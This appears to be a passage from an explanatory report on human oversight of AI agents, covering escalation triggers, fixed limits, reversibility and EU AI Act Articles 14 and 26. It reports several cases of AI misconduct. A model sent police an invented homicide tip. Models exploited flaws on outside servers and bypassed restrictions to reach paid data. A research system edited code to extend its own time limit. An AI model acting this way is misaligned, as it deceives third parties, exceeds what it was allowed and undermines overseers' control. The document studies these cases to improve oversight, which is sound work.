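Some remedies can work against each other. Rotating overseers keeps them alert, but whoever takes over mid-run has to work out what has happened so far. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early for that reason. An organisation whose overseers work in shifts therefore has to allow time for handovers.

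Baum and colleagues would have the overseer write four kinds of content before a run. For the charity, they might be:

1. **Purpose:** every donor gets a correct statement.
2. **Boundaries:** email nobody except donors.
3. **Considerations:** a donor is a person, and people may share an email address.
4. **Escalation triggers:** stop if the number of donors falls, and stop before sending anything.

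The third item would have prevented the error, but only if somebody had thought of it. The fourth would have stopped the run even if nobody had thought about couples, because the number of records fell from 8,000 to 7,700. Setting a trigger based on an outcome takes less foresight than predicting how the agent will go wrong.

Written limits can also address patterns that nobody would see in single actions. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a researcher's calendar and has a good reason for each meeting it declines. Over a week, most of the declined meetings are with students the researcher is supposed to supervise. The researcher can discover this by comparing the whole week with a stated commitment to students, and then revise the agent's priorities.

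The proposals differ on how much a person must do during a run. Mitchell and colleagues argue that no test can cover everything an agent might do, so people have to assess its actions as they happen. Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns may come too late. The interviews support their first point, since even experienced developers seldom watched their agents. But nobody has shown that people write adequate limits for agents, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documented limits can create an illusion of control. They conclude that organisations should wait to deploy any high-risk agent that can't meet the paper's design requirements.

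### The false murder tip

An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 shows the uses and limits of reviewing an agent's actions afterwards. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to generate example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a page with a tip form, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description.

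Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions. They barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote them anticipated several dangers but missed this one, just as the charity never mentioned that two donors might share an address.

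A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip.

Anthropic's report also described models exploiting software flaws on outside servers and bypassing restrictions to reach data that sites charged for. Findings like these can improve later runs, but they came too late to prevent the actions, and the review may have missed others. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

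### Fixed limits and reversible actions

Turning off an agent's internet access prevents it from submitting false tips through online forms, even if nobody is monitoring for this or foresaw it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general case for such limits. Approval becomes largely a formality when the reviewer lacks evidence, time, authority or a way to change the outcome. Designers should therefore restrict what an agent can do without further authorisation and reserve people's attention for the most consequential decisions.

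A limit works best where the agent cannot change it. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A written instruction is even weaker, because it works only if the model follows it.

Choosing the right limit can be difficult. If the charity had barred the agent from deleting records in its databases, the deletion would still have gone ahead, because the agent edited an exported file. A bar on editing files would have made the migration impossible. A better limit would be to have the mail system block the emails until the recipient list included every donor in the old database.

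The charity could also make the mailing reversible for a while by holding the emails in a queue for a day. The expected harm would then be

P(error) × P(nobody finds it in time) × harm

Suppose again that 5% of runs reach the mailing with an error, and that a wrong mailing is as bad as losing 1,200 minutes of staff time. If staff find half of the errors during the day's delay, the expected harm per run falls from 60 minutes to 30. The delay achieves nothing if nobody looks at the list, and a defect that triggers no warning gives staff no reason to look. Reversibility therefore gives people more time but still depends on their awareness, whereas a fixed limit can work without that awareness.

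The software also has to ask before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks only after an irreversible action is notifying the person, who no longer has any control.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many uses in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify as high-risk, but the charity's migration almost certainly would not. Langer and colleagues also note that the Act does not oblige people who use AI privately to oversee it.

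The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
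- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A company could therefore break the law by assigning oversight to someone without the authority to stop the agent, even if the software has a well-designed stop button.

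Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2, 2026 to most high-risk uses, and a year later to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Because the dates may have changed, an organisation should check the Act's current text for the one that applies to its system.

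### Can people meet the duty on long runs?

Some parts of the oversight duty are easy to meet however long the agent runs. A provider can supply a stop button, and a deployer can give someone the authority to press it. Training can teach overseers about automation bias, but they may still fail to resist it. Experts become complacent too. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most silent defects despite a warning about the automatic checks.

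Monitoring for unexpected performance is the hardest part. No experiment described here shows that a person can follow a hundred-step run well enough to notice a silent defect. The studies of shorter tasks are discouraging, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed avoided the problem by keeping tasks small. If Article 14 required overseers to understand every action as it happened, the evidence would suggest that most could not comply.

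The Act does not clearly require that. It requires oversight proportionate to the risk, and Baum and colleagues argue that combining preset limits with triggers that call in a person is compatible with Article 14. For agents, they take "unexpected performance" to mean the pattern of a whole run rather than a single action. Lawyers have not settled the matter, and participants in Langer and colleagues' seminar asked whether the Act permits highly autonomous AI in high-risk settings at all.

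A deployer that relies on this reading still needs evidence that its overseers notice problems in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect errors, how well and quickly they intervene, how much mental effort it takes and whether they can repair the damage. A company using an agent to rank job applicants could plant errors in long practice runs and count how many its overseers catch before any rejection letters go out.
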